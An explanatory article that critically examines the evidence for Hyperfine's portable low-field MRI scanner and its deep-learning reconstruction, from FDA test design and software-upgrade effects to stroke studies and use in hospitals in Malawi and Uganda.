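The accuracy test used simulated raw data. Hyperfine started with finished images, including Swoop scans, high-field scans and images with artificial contrast, and calculated the corresponding raw data. It then reconstructed those data with both methods and compared the results with the starting images. Learned reconstruction had a lower normalised squared error and a higher SSIM for every model and every set of test images, but Hyperfine didn't publish the size of the improvement.

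This test could expose a network that badly distorts anatomy or adds a large false structure, because the correct image is known. But a network that erased a 4 mm lesion and halved the error everywhere else would easily beat linear reconstruction, because a lesion that small has almost no effect on a whole-brain score.

The starting images also affect the result. A Swoop image used as a target contains some noise, so a network that correctly removes this noise produces an image that matches the target less closely. Shimron and colleagues showed that noise in the reference images can change which of several reconstruction methods appears best. The simulated raw data may also be easier to reconstruct than real data, since Khole and colleagues found that real portable scans lose detail that simulated ones keep, although they did not measure this for Hyperfine's algorithm.

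Hyperfine also inspected images with movement and "zipper" artefacts, and found that the learned reconstruction left them visible. This is useful because a network that turned interference into plausible tissue would hide the problem with the scan.

For the contrast test, two radiologists annotated and reviewed visible abnormalities in 46 images from 15 patients. The 58 abnormalities included strokes, bleeding, tumours and white matter lesions. Hyperfine calculated the contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) between each marked region and healthy white matter. To pass, learned reconstruction needed a significantly higher average CNR than linear reconstruction for each type of scan.

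The FDA summary reports that the contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) was equal or higher "in all cases" and concludes that learned reconstruction does not unexpectedly remove abnormalities or reduce their contrast. But a higher CNR doesn't establish this. If a lesion has a brightness of 150, white matter has a brightness of 100 and the noise has a spread of 10, the CNR is 5. A network that cut the noise to 4 and the lesion's brightness to 130 would raise the CNR to 7.5, even though the lesion lost 40% of its contrast. The test could only catch a lesion whose contrast fell by a larger proportion than the noise.

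The effective sample was also smaller than the 464 regions Hyperfine measured, because the company counted each abnormality once for every slice where it appeared, or eight times on average. Regions from the same abnormality probably respond to the software in similar ways. If all eight responded identically, an analysis that treated them as independent would underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

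In the reader test, five outside radiologists compared learned and linear versions of the same scans side by side, using 167 images from 32 patients. They rated noise, sharpness, contrast, geometry, artefacts and overall quality, and whether the two versions supported the same diagnosis. A score of 0 meant the learned version was neither better nor worse than the linear one, and 2 was the best possible score. The median was 2 in every category.

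A radiologist comparing the two versions should notice if a lesion that is obvious in the linear image is missing from the learned one. However, a median can hide many poor ratings. If all five radiologists rated every image, each category had 835 ratings, and the median would be 2 even if 400 of them were lower.

A spot that appears only in the deep-learning image is harder to judge. The network may have revealed a real lesion by removing noise, or it may have created a false one from the noise. The radiologists had no high-field scan for comparison, so they could have counted a false lesion as an improvement. In the Ugandan study, surgeons accepted nearly all the enhanced images until they saw the originals.

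None of the three tests could detect a lesion that was missing from both reconstructions. They were also unlikely to detect a small false lesion in healthy tissue, because it would barely change the accuracy scores and would be included in the contrast test only if a radiologist had mistaken it for a real one. A 3-tesla scan of each patient would help by showing which lesions the Swoop had missed and which spots in the learned image were real.

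### How the test sets differ

Hyperfine used the same three tests for the other clearances. The table gives the number of people and images in each.

| Clearance | Accuracy test | Contrast test | Reader test |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, older scanner (K251276) | 44 people, 92 images; diffusion: 34 people, 65 images | 43 people, 95 images | 46 people, 177 images |
| May 2025, redesigned scanner (K250236) | 40 people, 111 images; diffusion: 29 people, 94 images | 15 people, 46 images | 32 people, 167 images |
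| December 2025, diffusion only (K253489) | 8 people, 31 images | 12 people, 45 images | 34 people, 102 images |
| August 2026, cubic voxels added (K262622) | 50 people, 206 images | 13 people, 51 images | 41 people, 152 images |

The older scanner had the strongest contrast test, with almost three times as many patients as the redesigned scanner's test. It also had the best evidence for young children, who, according to the FDA, made up 16% of its main accuracy set and 6% of its reader set (counting children up to the age of two). Neither the redesigned scanner's test sets nor those of August 2026 included anyone identified as younger than two, although age was unknown for almost half the people in the 2026 accuracy and reader sets. The FDA cleared every version for newborns, whose small brains and reversed tissue contrast differ most from an adult's.

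The December 2025 tests covered only diffusion scans. The accuracy test had eight people, and 87% of the set was male, according to the FDA (2025). Innolitics' *Swoop® Portable MR Imaging® System*, a copy of the same file, reports that four radiologists rated the scans of 34 patients in the reader test, and the median score was again 2 in every category. The test used 102 images, three from each patient's scan, so they don't represent 102 separate cases.

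Hyperfine had not changed the networks, but it repeated the tests in 2026 because they now had to process new kinds of scan, an acquisition shift within the scanner. The accuracy scores were similar to those for earlier software versions, and learned reconstruction again beat linear reconstruction. But only 21 of the 152 images in the reader test had cubic voxels, including five T1-weighted and five T2-weighted images.

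### BrainInsight and the change of images in 2022

Changes to the Swoop scanner's reconstruction can also affect any model that analyses its scans. Hyperfine had this problem with its own product, BrainInsight. The software outlines the brain and its lateral ventricles and measures midline shift, the distance by which swelling or bleeding has pushed the middle of the brain to one side.

The FDA first cleared BrainInsight in January 2021, according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA files. That version processed conventional low-field images. In July 2022 the FDA cleared a new version, with networks that Hyperfine had changed to process AI-reconstructed images. The patients and the type of scanner were the same, but the images were different enough for Hyperfine to change the networks.

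Hyperfine tested the new version on T1- and T2-weighted scans of people aged 19 to 77, with conditions such as stroke, tumours and multiple sclerosis. The number of people is not public. According to Innolitics, the Dice score for the left ventricle was 0.84 on T1-weighted scans and 0.81 on T2-weighted scans; the human annotators scored 0.90 and 0.84. Whole-brain scores were 0.95 and 0.96, and the average error in midline shift was about 1 mm.

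A version cleared in December 2022 added fast T2-weighted and FLAIR scans and extended the ventricle and midline measurements to children from the age of two. Its test images came from versions 8.3 and 8.4 of the Swoop's software. Innolitics gives these results:

| Structure and scan | Dice, BrainInsight | Dice, annotators | Volume difference, BrainInsight | Volume difference, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
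| Left ventricle, T1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 25% | 9% |
| Left ventricle, T2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 27% | 21% |
| Left ventricle, fast T2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 26% | 17% |
| Left ventricle, FLAIR | 0.89 | 0.93 | 9% | 7% |
| Whole brain, T1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 3% | 2% |
| Whole brain, T2 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 5% | 5% |

The Dice score for the left ventricle on T1-weighted scans was almost the same as in July, but the difference in volume had grown from 8% to 25%. One likely reason is that about 29% of the people in the new test set were under 18. Young people usually have small ventricles, so an error of a millilitre or two is a large percentage of the volume.

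BrainInsight still passed, because it was required to differ from the annotators no more than they differed from one another. For the left ventricle on T1-weighted scans, this discrepancy was 0.17 for BrainInsight and 0.18 for the average annotator. If the discrepancy is one minus the Dice score, as seems likely, two people outlining the same ventricle on a portable scan would have a Dice score of only about 0.82. The annotators score higher in the table partly because the reference used there combined their own outlines.

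Overlap was therefore good enough by human standards, but the volume error on T1-weighted scans was almost three times the annotators'. A doctor checking whether a child's ventricles are growing depends on the volume. BrainInsight automatically checks tissue contrast, scan settings and alignment with a standard brain, and a physician must review its results. Those checks could catch a scan of the wrong type but could miss a small, consistent shift in where the ventricle's edge appears.

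### Brain volumes before and after an upgrade

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University examined the effect of upgrades on measurements more directly in their repeat-scan study, which Hyperfine partly funded. They scanned 20 healthy adults twice within a week, ten under software version 8.8.1 and ten under version 9.0.0, and measured the brains with SynthSeg. Hyperfine told them that version 9.0.0 had improved reconstruction and denoising networks and a new network that adds voxels after reconstruction. The new network matches Optive AI's learned interpolation, so 9.0.0 may be an Optive AI release.

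Repeatability was already high for most large structures under the older version. The table shows the intraclass correlations for those that were not, with figures from other people's repeat scans at 3 tesla:

| Structure and scan | Version 8.8.1 | Version 9.0.0 | 3 T |
|---|---|---|---|
| White matter, T2 | 0.892 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Deep grey matter, T1 | 0.883 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Cerebellum, T1 | 0.669 | 0.946 | 0.923 |
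| Cerebellum, T2 | 0.728 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The newer software matched the hospital scanner on these measures, but the learned steps may not be the only reason. Version 9.0.0 also changed the scan settings and improved the correction for unwanted magnetic fields from the gradients. The two groups were also made up of different people, with average ages of 45 and 62. Each group had ten people, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the cerebellum's 0.669 runs from 0.15 to 0.90.

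Two people had scans under both versions. Their brain volumes before and after the upgrade were almost perfectly correlated, but most regions measured smaller afterwards. This shift was larger than the usual difference between two scans under the same version. The cerebellum measured larger because the older images had lost signal there and the program had left out part of it.

Testing repeatability within each version can't detect such a shift, which could look like disease in a patient. If an upgrade made the hippocampus measure 4% smaller, a memory-clinic patient would seem to have suddenly lost about a year's worth of tissue. The researchers suggest a simple scaling factor might correct most regions, but two people are too few to establish one, and it would apply only to these two versions. They recommend keeping the same software throughout a long study where possible.

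Upgrades have also changed scans of people with multiple sclerosis. Traboulsee and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers repeatedly before and after software upgrades, and HMP Global Learning Network's *Portable Ultra-Low Field MRI Shows Promise in Multiple Sclerosis Monitoring* gives figures from their conference presentation. The SSIM between repeat scans rose from 0.958 to 0.962 on T2-weighted images and from 0.931 to 0.943 on FLAIR images.

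These small gains show that the images became more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, since the software could have removed a faint lesion from both scans. In patients, the researchers reported that lesions around the brainstem and cerebellum, in the lower part of the brain, had become easier to see. Thommana and colleagues' raters had found none of the few lesions there on older portable scans, so the improvement could be real, but the assessment was only visual. The team is now comparing the Swoop with 3-tesla scanners to see how many new lesions it detects.

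## Portable MRI at the bedside and where radiologists are scarce

A trained physician has to interpret every Swoop scan, which is easy to arrange in an American intensive care unit. *Case-based review of low-field MRI in resource-constrained settings* (Chetcuti and Chilungulo, 2025) reports that Malawi has about one consultant radiologist for every 7 million people, compared with one for about every 14,500 in the United Kingdom. In the American hospital, the portable scan spares a sick patient a trip to another scanner and specialists can compare it with other images, while in Malawi it may be the only image ever taken of the patient's brain. An automated reader would be most useful in Malawi, but its mistakes would also be hardest to notice there.

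### Stroke patients who stay in bed

Moving critically ill patients through a hospital can cause heart and breathing problems, and the move is often delayed. In *Portable, low-field magnetic resonance imaging enables highly accessible and dynamic bedside evaluation*, Yuen, Prabhat and colleagues (2022) therefore used a Swoop to scan 50 patients at their bedsides in Yale New Haven Hospital. All had an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. An examination took about 25 minutes, and ventilators, infusion pumps and dialysis machines kept running nearby.

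The researchers saw the infarct, the patch of damaged tissue, in 45 of the 50 patients (90%). The five infarcts they missed were 4 to 10 mm across, and movement had ruined the diffusion scan of one of those five patients.

This was an easy test because the readers looked at the hospital scan before searching for the same infarct on the portable one. Every patient had an infarct, so the study couldn't measure how often a reader would see a stroke that wasn't there. Half of the patients were scanned at least 37 hours after they were last well, whereas emergency doctors need an answer within hours. The portable scan showed the infarct in four of the six patients scanned on arrival in the emergency department.

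The best argument for the scanner comes from a study of four COVID-19 patients in intensive care. In two of them, the portable scan revealed a previously unknown stroke when doctors considered moving the patients unfeasible. Conventional scans later confirmed both strokes. Matthew Rosen, who co-authored the study, is a founder of Hyperfine and owns shares in it.

Small strokes are hard to see partly because the Swoop's original diffusion scan measured water movement in only one direction. In *Enhanced Detection of Acute Ischemic Stroke With Low-Field MRI*, Sorby-Adams, Pinter and colleagues (2026) compared that scan with one that averages measurements from three perpendicular directions. They studied 95 patients with suspected stroke at three American hospitals. Hospital MRI showed a stroke in 62, and the other 33 had conditions that resemble one, so this study could measure false alarms.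 Two specialists with over ten years' experience read the images.

| Diffusion scan | Patients | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 87 | 78% (65–88%) | 97% (83–100%) |
| Three directions | 28 | 95% (72–100%) | 100% (69–100%) |

Sensitivity is the share of strokes the readers found, and specificity is the share of patients without a stroke whom they correctly cleared. Twenty patients had both kinds of scan. The three-direction scan looks clearly better, but its perfect specificity seems to come from about ten patients, since that number would give a lower confidence limit of 69%. Readers who wrongly saw a stroke in a quarter of patients without one would still get ten out of ten right about 6% of the time.

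Hyperfine's leaflet for doctors, *Welcome to the New Era of Portable MRI* (2026), describes this as a 95-patient study in which three-direction scans distinguished strokes from other conditions with 100% accuracy. Only 28 patients had those scans, and the readers missed some of the strokes.

The leaflet also advertises detection of lesions as small as 2.8 mm. In the paper, this is the maximum diameter of a lesion with a volume of 0.15 ml. The two figures can't both be right, because a sphere 2.8 mm across holds only about 0.012 ml, and a sphere of 0.15 ml is 6.6 mm across. If the volume is correct, the improved scan's limit is close to the one in *Low-Field and Portable MRI for Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Borkar, Jeggari and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review that found detection less reliable for lesions smaller than 5 to 6 mm.

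The study excluded patients whose first CT scan showed bleeding, so it didn't test whether a portable scan can detect a bleed, which is the most urgent thing to check in a suspected stroke. Doctors have to rule out bleeding before giving drugs that dissolve clots, because the drugs can make a bleed worse. The Swoop also has no scan yet that shows a blocked large artery or the tissue that treatment might still save. For patients with a suspected stroke, the portable scan is therefore an addition to CT, not a replacement.

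The US National Institutes of Health, the American Heart Association and the Fulbright Commission funded the work. Hyperfine supplied the scanners under sponsored research agreements, and two of its employees were co-authors. The paper states that the company had no part in designing the study, but it lists one of those employees as a contributor to the design.

### Queen Elizabeth Central Hospital

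In 2021, Queen Elizabeth Central Hospital in Blantyre, Malawi, became the first site in sub-Saharan Africa to install a Swoop. A research group had acquired the scanner, but doctors also began using it for patients because they had no other way to get cross-sectional images of the brain.

Chetcuti and Chilungulo reviewed all 43 scan requests that the hospital's pediatricians made between March 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 31 led to a scan, about one a month. The paper records don't show what happened to the other 12 children. Some may have died before they could be scanned, since families often reach the hospital very late, and others may have left the hospital.

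The radiologist found no significant abnormality in 13 of the 31 children. The most common findings in the others were enlarged ventricles (five children), unexplained swelling of the cortex (four) and abscesses (three).

The scans could change a child's treatment, as in two cases where the decision did not depend on detecting a lesion as small as 3 mm. In a 12-year-old boy with a severe head injury, the scan showed a slightly dented skull and a shallow collection of blood, without significant brain swelling. His doctors decided against surgery, and a week later he had no lasting symptoms. A four-year-old boy was still in a coma after treatment for suspected cerebral malaria. His scan showed a shrunken temporal lobe and a narrowed artery, which pointed to an older disease, and no abscess that would have needed urgent surgery.

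The radiologist rated the images good to excellent and felt confident in the diagnoses. But without CT or high-field MRI for comparison, nobody could count what the portable scans had missed. The most impressive finding was walls about a millimetre thick inside the ventricles, detail that enhancement can erase in infant hydrocephalus, but ultrasound had already identified the walls.

Running the scanner requires little training. Staff in Blantyre learned in a day, and a team at another Malawian hospital, Zomba Central, took a three-day course in scanning sleeping infants. Vokhiwa, Chetcuti and colleagues (2026) report in *Feasibility, image quality, and analytic usability of mobile 64 mT ultra-low-field MRI* that the Zomba team obtained at least one scan at 654 of 810 planned research visits. Keeping the machine working is harder. The Zomba team had to add battery and generator backup for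 power cuts, and in Blantyre people often blame dust and heat for breakdowns. Uneven floors and narrow doorways can also make a wheeled scanner hard to move.

*MRI in Clinical Practice* (Vokhiwa, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes diagnosis and treatment with portable MRI in a Malawian hospital and may provide more evidence on patients. The group, which includes a Hyperfine employee, presented it in Cape Town in May 2026 at the annual meeting of the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine (ISMRM). The clinical findings are not yet public because the society releases full abstracts about two years after a meeting.

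Reading the scans takes years of training, which Malawi has only recently begun to provide. The country's new radiology residency is graduating its first three doctors, according to *Building Malawi's MRI Future*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. Malawi has roughly 20 million people and one consultant radiologist per 7 million, or about three in total, so the three graduates could double that number.

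The residents take a four-year MRI course developed with the charity RAD-AID. They interpret complete cases, write reports and review them online with specialists abroad. The teachers report that the residents' accuracy has improved markedly. The course prepares them for three to five conventional MRI scanners that Malawi plans to install, but much of what they learn should also help them read portable scans.

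Kenya is much better supplied, with 248 radiologists for 53.3 million people, or about one for every 215,000. But a radiologist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi told the ISMRM meeting that the hospital has no AI tools for making, reconstructing or reporting MRI scans, according to AuntMinnie's *ISMRM*.

### A scanner built in Mbarara

Mbarara University of Science and Technology in Uganda has a scanner that its own engineers helped build. It cost about $30,000 and has a 46-millitesla magnet that weighs under 100 kg. The team assembled it on site in 2023, using gradient coils wound in Uganda from copper wire on 3D-printed frames. Its first image, of a bell pepper, took hours.

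*In-vivo imaging with a low-cost MRI scanner and cloud data processing* (Guallart-Naval, Asiimwe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spanish and Ugandan engineers made the scanner good enough to scan people. The main problem was electrical interference, which varied with activity in the building and the state of the power grid. After the team rebuilt the grounding and shielding and made a receiving coil that fits the head, noise usually stayed below three times the thermal limit, the unavoidable noise from the random motion of charges. A scanner at three times the limit would still need to scan for nine times as long to get images with as little noise as one at the limit.

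On the Mbarara scanner, a T1-weighted brain scan took 33 minutes and a T2-weighted one took 44, compared with about four and six minutes on a Swoop. The Mbarara T1-weighted voxels were slightly larger than a Swoop's. The T2-weighted voxels were about four to six times as large as those in the Swoop's standard T2-weighted scan, depending on the Swoop's software version. Power cuts still interrupt the work and sometimes ruin a scan. Even small repairs can take a long time. When a diode that costs a few cents elsewhere failed, the team couldn't buy one locally and had to wait for a more expensive one of lower quality.

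The magnet's field is also very uneven, varying by about 4,700 parts per million, or 216 microtesla, across a sphere 20 cm wide. In the earlier example of distortion, an error of 20 microtesla shifted tissue by 2 mm. Software can largely undo such shifts if it has a map of the field, but the calculation requires powerful graphics processors, which the university doesn't have. The scanner therefore sends its raw signals over the internet to Tyger, an open-source system from Microsoft Research that runs the reconstruction on remote computers. Two of the study's co-authors work for Microsoft.

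The remote software also removes noise with SNRAware, a model from Microsoft Research, according to TechTrends' *Cloud Technology Is Helping Bring Better MRI Scans to Rural Uganda*. The team has scanned dozens of volunteers since 2025. At first it could image only part of the head, but it can now image the whole head.

Distortion correction uses a field map, an additional measurement that gives the software information about where tissue belongs. A learned denoiser adds no measurement and, like the Swoop's own denoiser, could remove a faint lesion. Unlike most Swoop users, the Mbarara team has the raw signals, so it can reconstruct the same scan with and without the denoiser and look for anything that appears in only one version.

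The researchers could also improve the scanner themselves. In *Low Field, High Impact*, Jones, Alexander and colleagues argue that scanners for poorer countries should be open and upgradeable, partly because conventional machines often stop working once their service contracts expire. But each local improvement is another acquisition shift for AI. A program that works on Swoop images would need retesting on the 46-millitesla scanner, and perhaps again after the team replaces a coil.

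### Programs that measure, flag or diagnose

A program that measures a brain scan produces a number, such as the volume of the ventricles, and a doctor interprets it. BrainInsight is a commercial program of this kind with FDA clearance. Researchers use WMH-SynthSeg and miniMORPH the same way. In the 95-patient stroke study, SynthSR and SynthSeg outlined brain regions so researchers could measure how even the signal was, but the two specialists themselves looked for the strokes.

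A scan that is good enough for measuring volumes isn't necessarily good enough for diagnosis. Vokhiwa, Chetcuti and colleagues checked whether their infant scans were good enough for measuring volumes, and separately had radiologists judge whether they could see the main structures well enough to assess them.

Flagging programs mark a suspicious scan or region, and a person then decides what it is. The LF-SynthSR developers produced an early example for portable scans, a map of unusual brightness, but its test included only two strokes, far too few to estimate sensitivity.

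Chetcuti and Chilungulo want scanners to have built-in automatic detection for specific questions that arise in hospitals like theirs. They propose that the scanner could also choose a short set of scans to suit the question. For example, if a child's head is growing too fast, it could check for enlarged ventricles. A portable scan could realistically show these because the ventricles are large and the fluid in them contrasts strongly with brain.

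The Swoop's US clearance doesn't allow a program to replace the person who reads the scans and issue a diagnosis that no doctor has checked. In Blantyre, a radiologist read the scans.

The evidence on automated diagnosis at 64 millitesla is weak. In the studies of brain age, dementia and hydrocephalus described earlier, researchers used programs to estimate ages or volumes but didn't test whether the programs could diagnose individual patients. Hyperfine's leaflet reports a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 99.3% for haemorrhage with "AI-enhanced portable MRI", but it's unclear from the wording whether a program found the bleeding or doctors found it on images that AI had processed.

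These examples don't come from a systematic search, so other tests of diagnostic models may well exist, but Chetcuti and Chilungulo report a serious shortage of machine-learning research on diseases common in poorer countries. A program that can measure brain shrinkage in elderly Americans may never have been trained on scans of abscesses in Malawian toddlers.

### When a fallible reading beats no reading

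In a small rural hospital in Malawi, a doctor often has to decide from the physical examination alone whether to send a patient to a city. The trip can be long and unsafe, and the family usually has to pay for it. Even an MRI reading with frequent mistakes could improve this decision. It could identify a child with an abscess who needs surgery, or spare a family the trip when the patient can have the same treatment locally.

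How useful it would be depends on how common disease is among the people scanned. Suppose that a program has a specificity of 90%, so it raises a false alarm for one in ten people without the disease, and that its accuracy is the same everywhere. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 scans, for two levels of sensitivity:

| Share with disease | Missed, 90% sensitivity | Missed, 70% sensitivity | False alarms | Correct alarms, 90% sensitivity |
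|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 180 | 40 | 540 of 580 (93%) |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 90 | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| 2% | 2 | 6 | 98 | 18 of 116 (16%) |

The first row resembles Blantyre, where doctors requested scans only for children they were worried about, so a high proportion of the children scanned (18 of 31, or 58%) had an abnormal result. There, most alarms would be correct, and missed disease would be the larger problem. The last row resembles screening, where more than five families would make an unnecessary journey for every one that needed to go. The program's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, so a company could truthfully advertise them for either.

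Where nobody can read the scans, a program's sensitivity should be compared with that of a doctor's examination, because patients without a scan still see a doctor. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients need a transfer and that doctors recognise 60 of them by examination. If the doctors simply follow a program with 70% sensitivity, they will transfer 70 of those patients. If the program finds only 50% of cases on local scans, they will transfer 50, and patients will be worse off than with no scanner, because a normal result will persuade doctors to keep some they would otherwise have sent.

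The hospital could avoid this by transferring a patient if either the doctor or the program suspects disease. If their mistakes are independent, the program with 70% sensitivity would find 28 of the 40 patients whom the doctors missed, for a total of 88. Even the worse program would raise the total to 80. The gains would probably be smaller, since an early abscess can cause both mild symptoms and a faint spot on the scan. This rule also adds the program's false alarms to the doctors' own, so it suits a deadly, treatable disease better than one for which a transfer would change little.

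All of these calculations require the program's sensitivity on local patients, and a hospital without a specialist has almost no way to measure it. If staff transfer only the patients whom the program flags, the city hospital will discover the false alarms. Patients whom the program misses will go home. If they get worse or die, perhaps nobody will connect this with the scan, so for years the program could seem more accurate than it is.

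If a program misses one case in ten, even a hospital that could check every diagnosis would need 29 true cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss (1 − 0.9²⁹ = 0.95). At the rate in Blantyre, where 18 children had abnormal scans in 32 months, collecting 29 cases would take more than four years, and the scanner's software would probably change in that time.

Image-only programs also lack some of the information that doctors use, such as a history of malaria or a recent fall, which can change what a grey patch probably means. Hyperfine's leaflet describes a comparison of portable and conventional scans in 125 patients. Agreement about structural disease was 92% when readers saw only the images and 98% when they also had the clinical context.

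Remote reading by a radiologist would keep this judgement and could reach many more hospitals than Malawi's few consultants can visit. Chetcuti and Chilungulo recommend that scanners for poorer countries have the internet connections this requires, although many rural hospitals have unreliable connections or none. A program could help by putting the most urgent scans first. If it missed an abscess, the child's scan would wait longer, but a radiologist would still read it.

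Remote radiologists could also look for missed disease by reading a random sample of the scans that the program labeled normal. If 10% of patients have the disease, a hundred such scans would contain, on average, between three and four missed cases at 70% sensitivity and about one at 90%. A few hundred readings could therefore reveal that a program is missing far too many cases. However, the radiologists would be reading the same portable scans, so they would also miss an abscess too small for the scanner to record.
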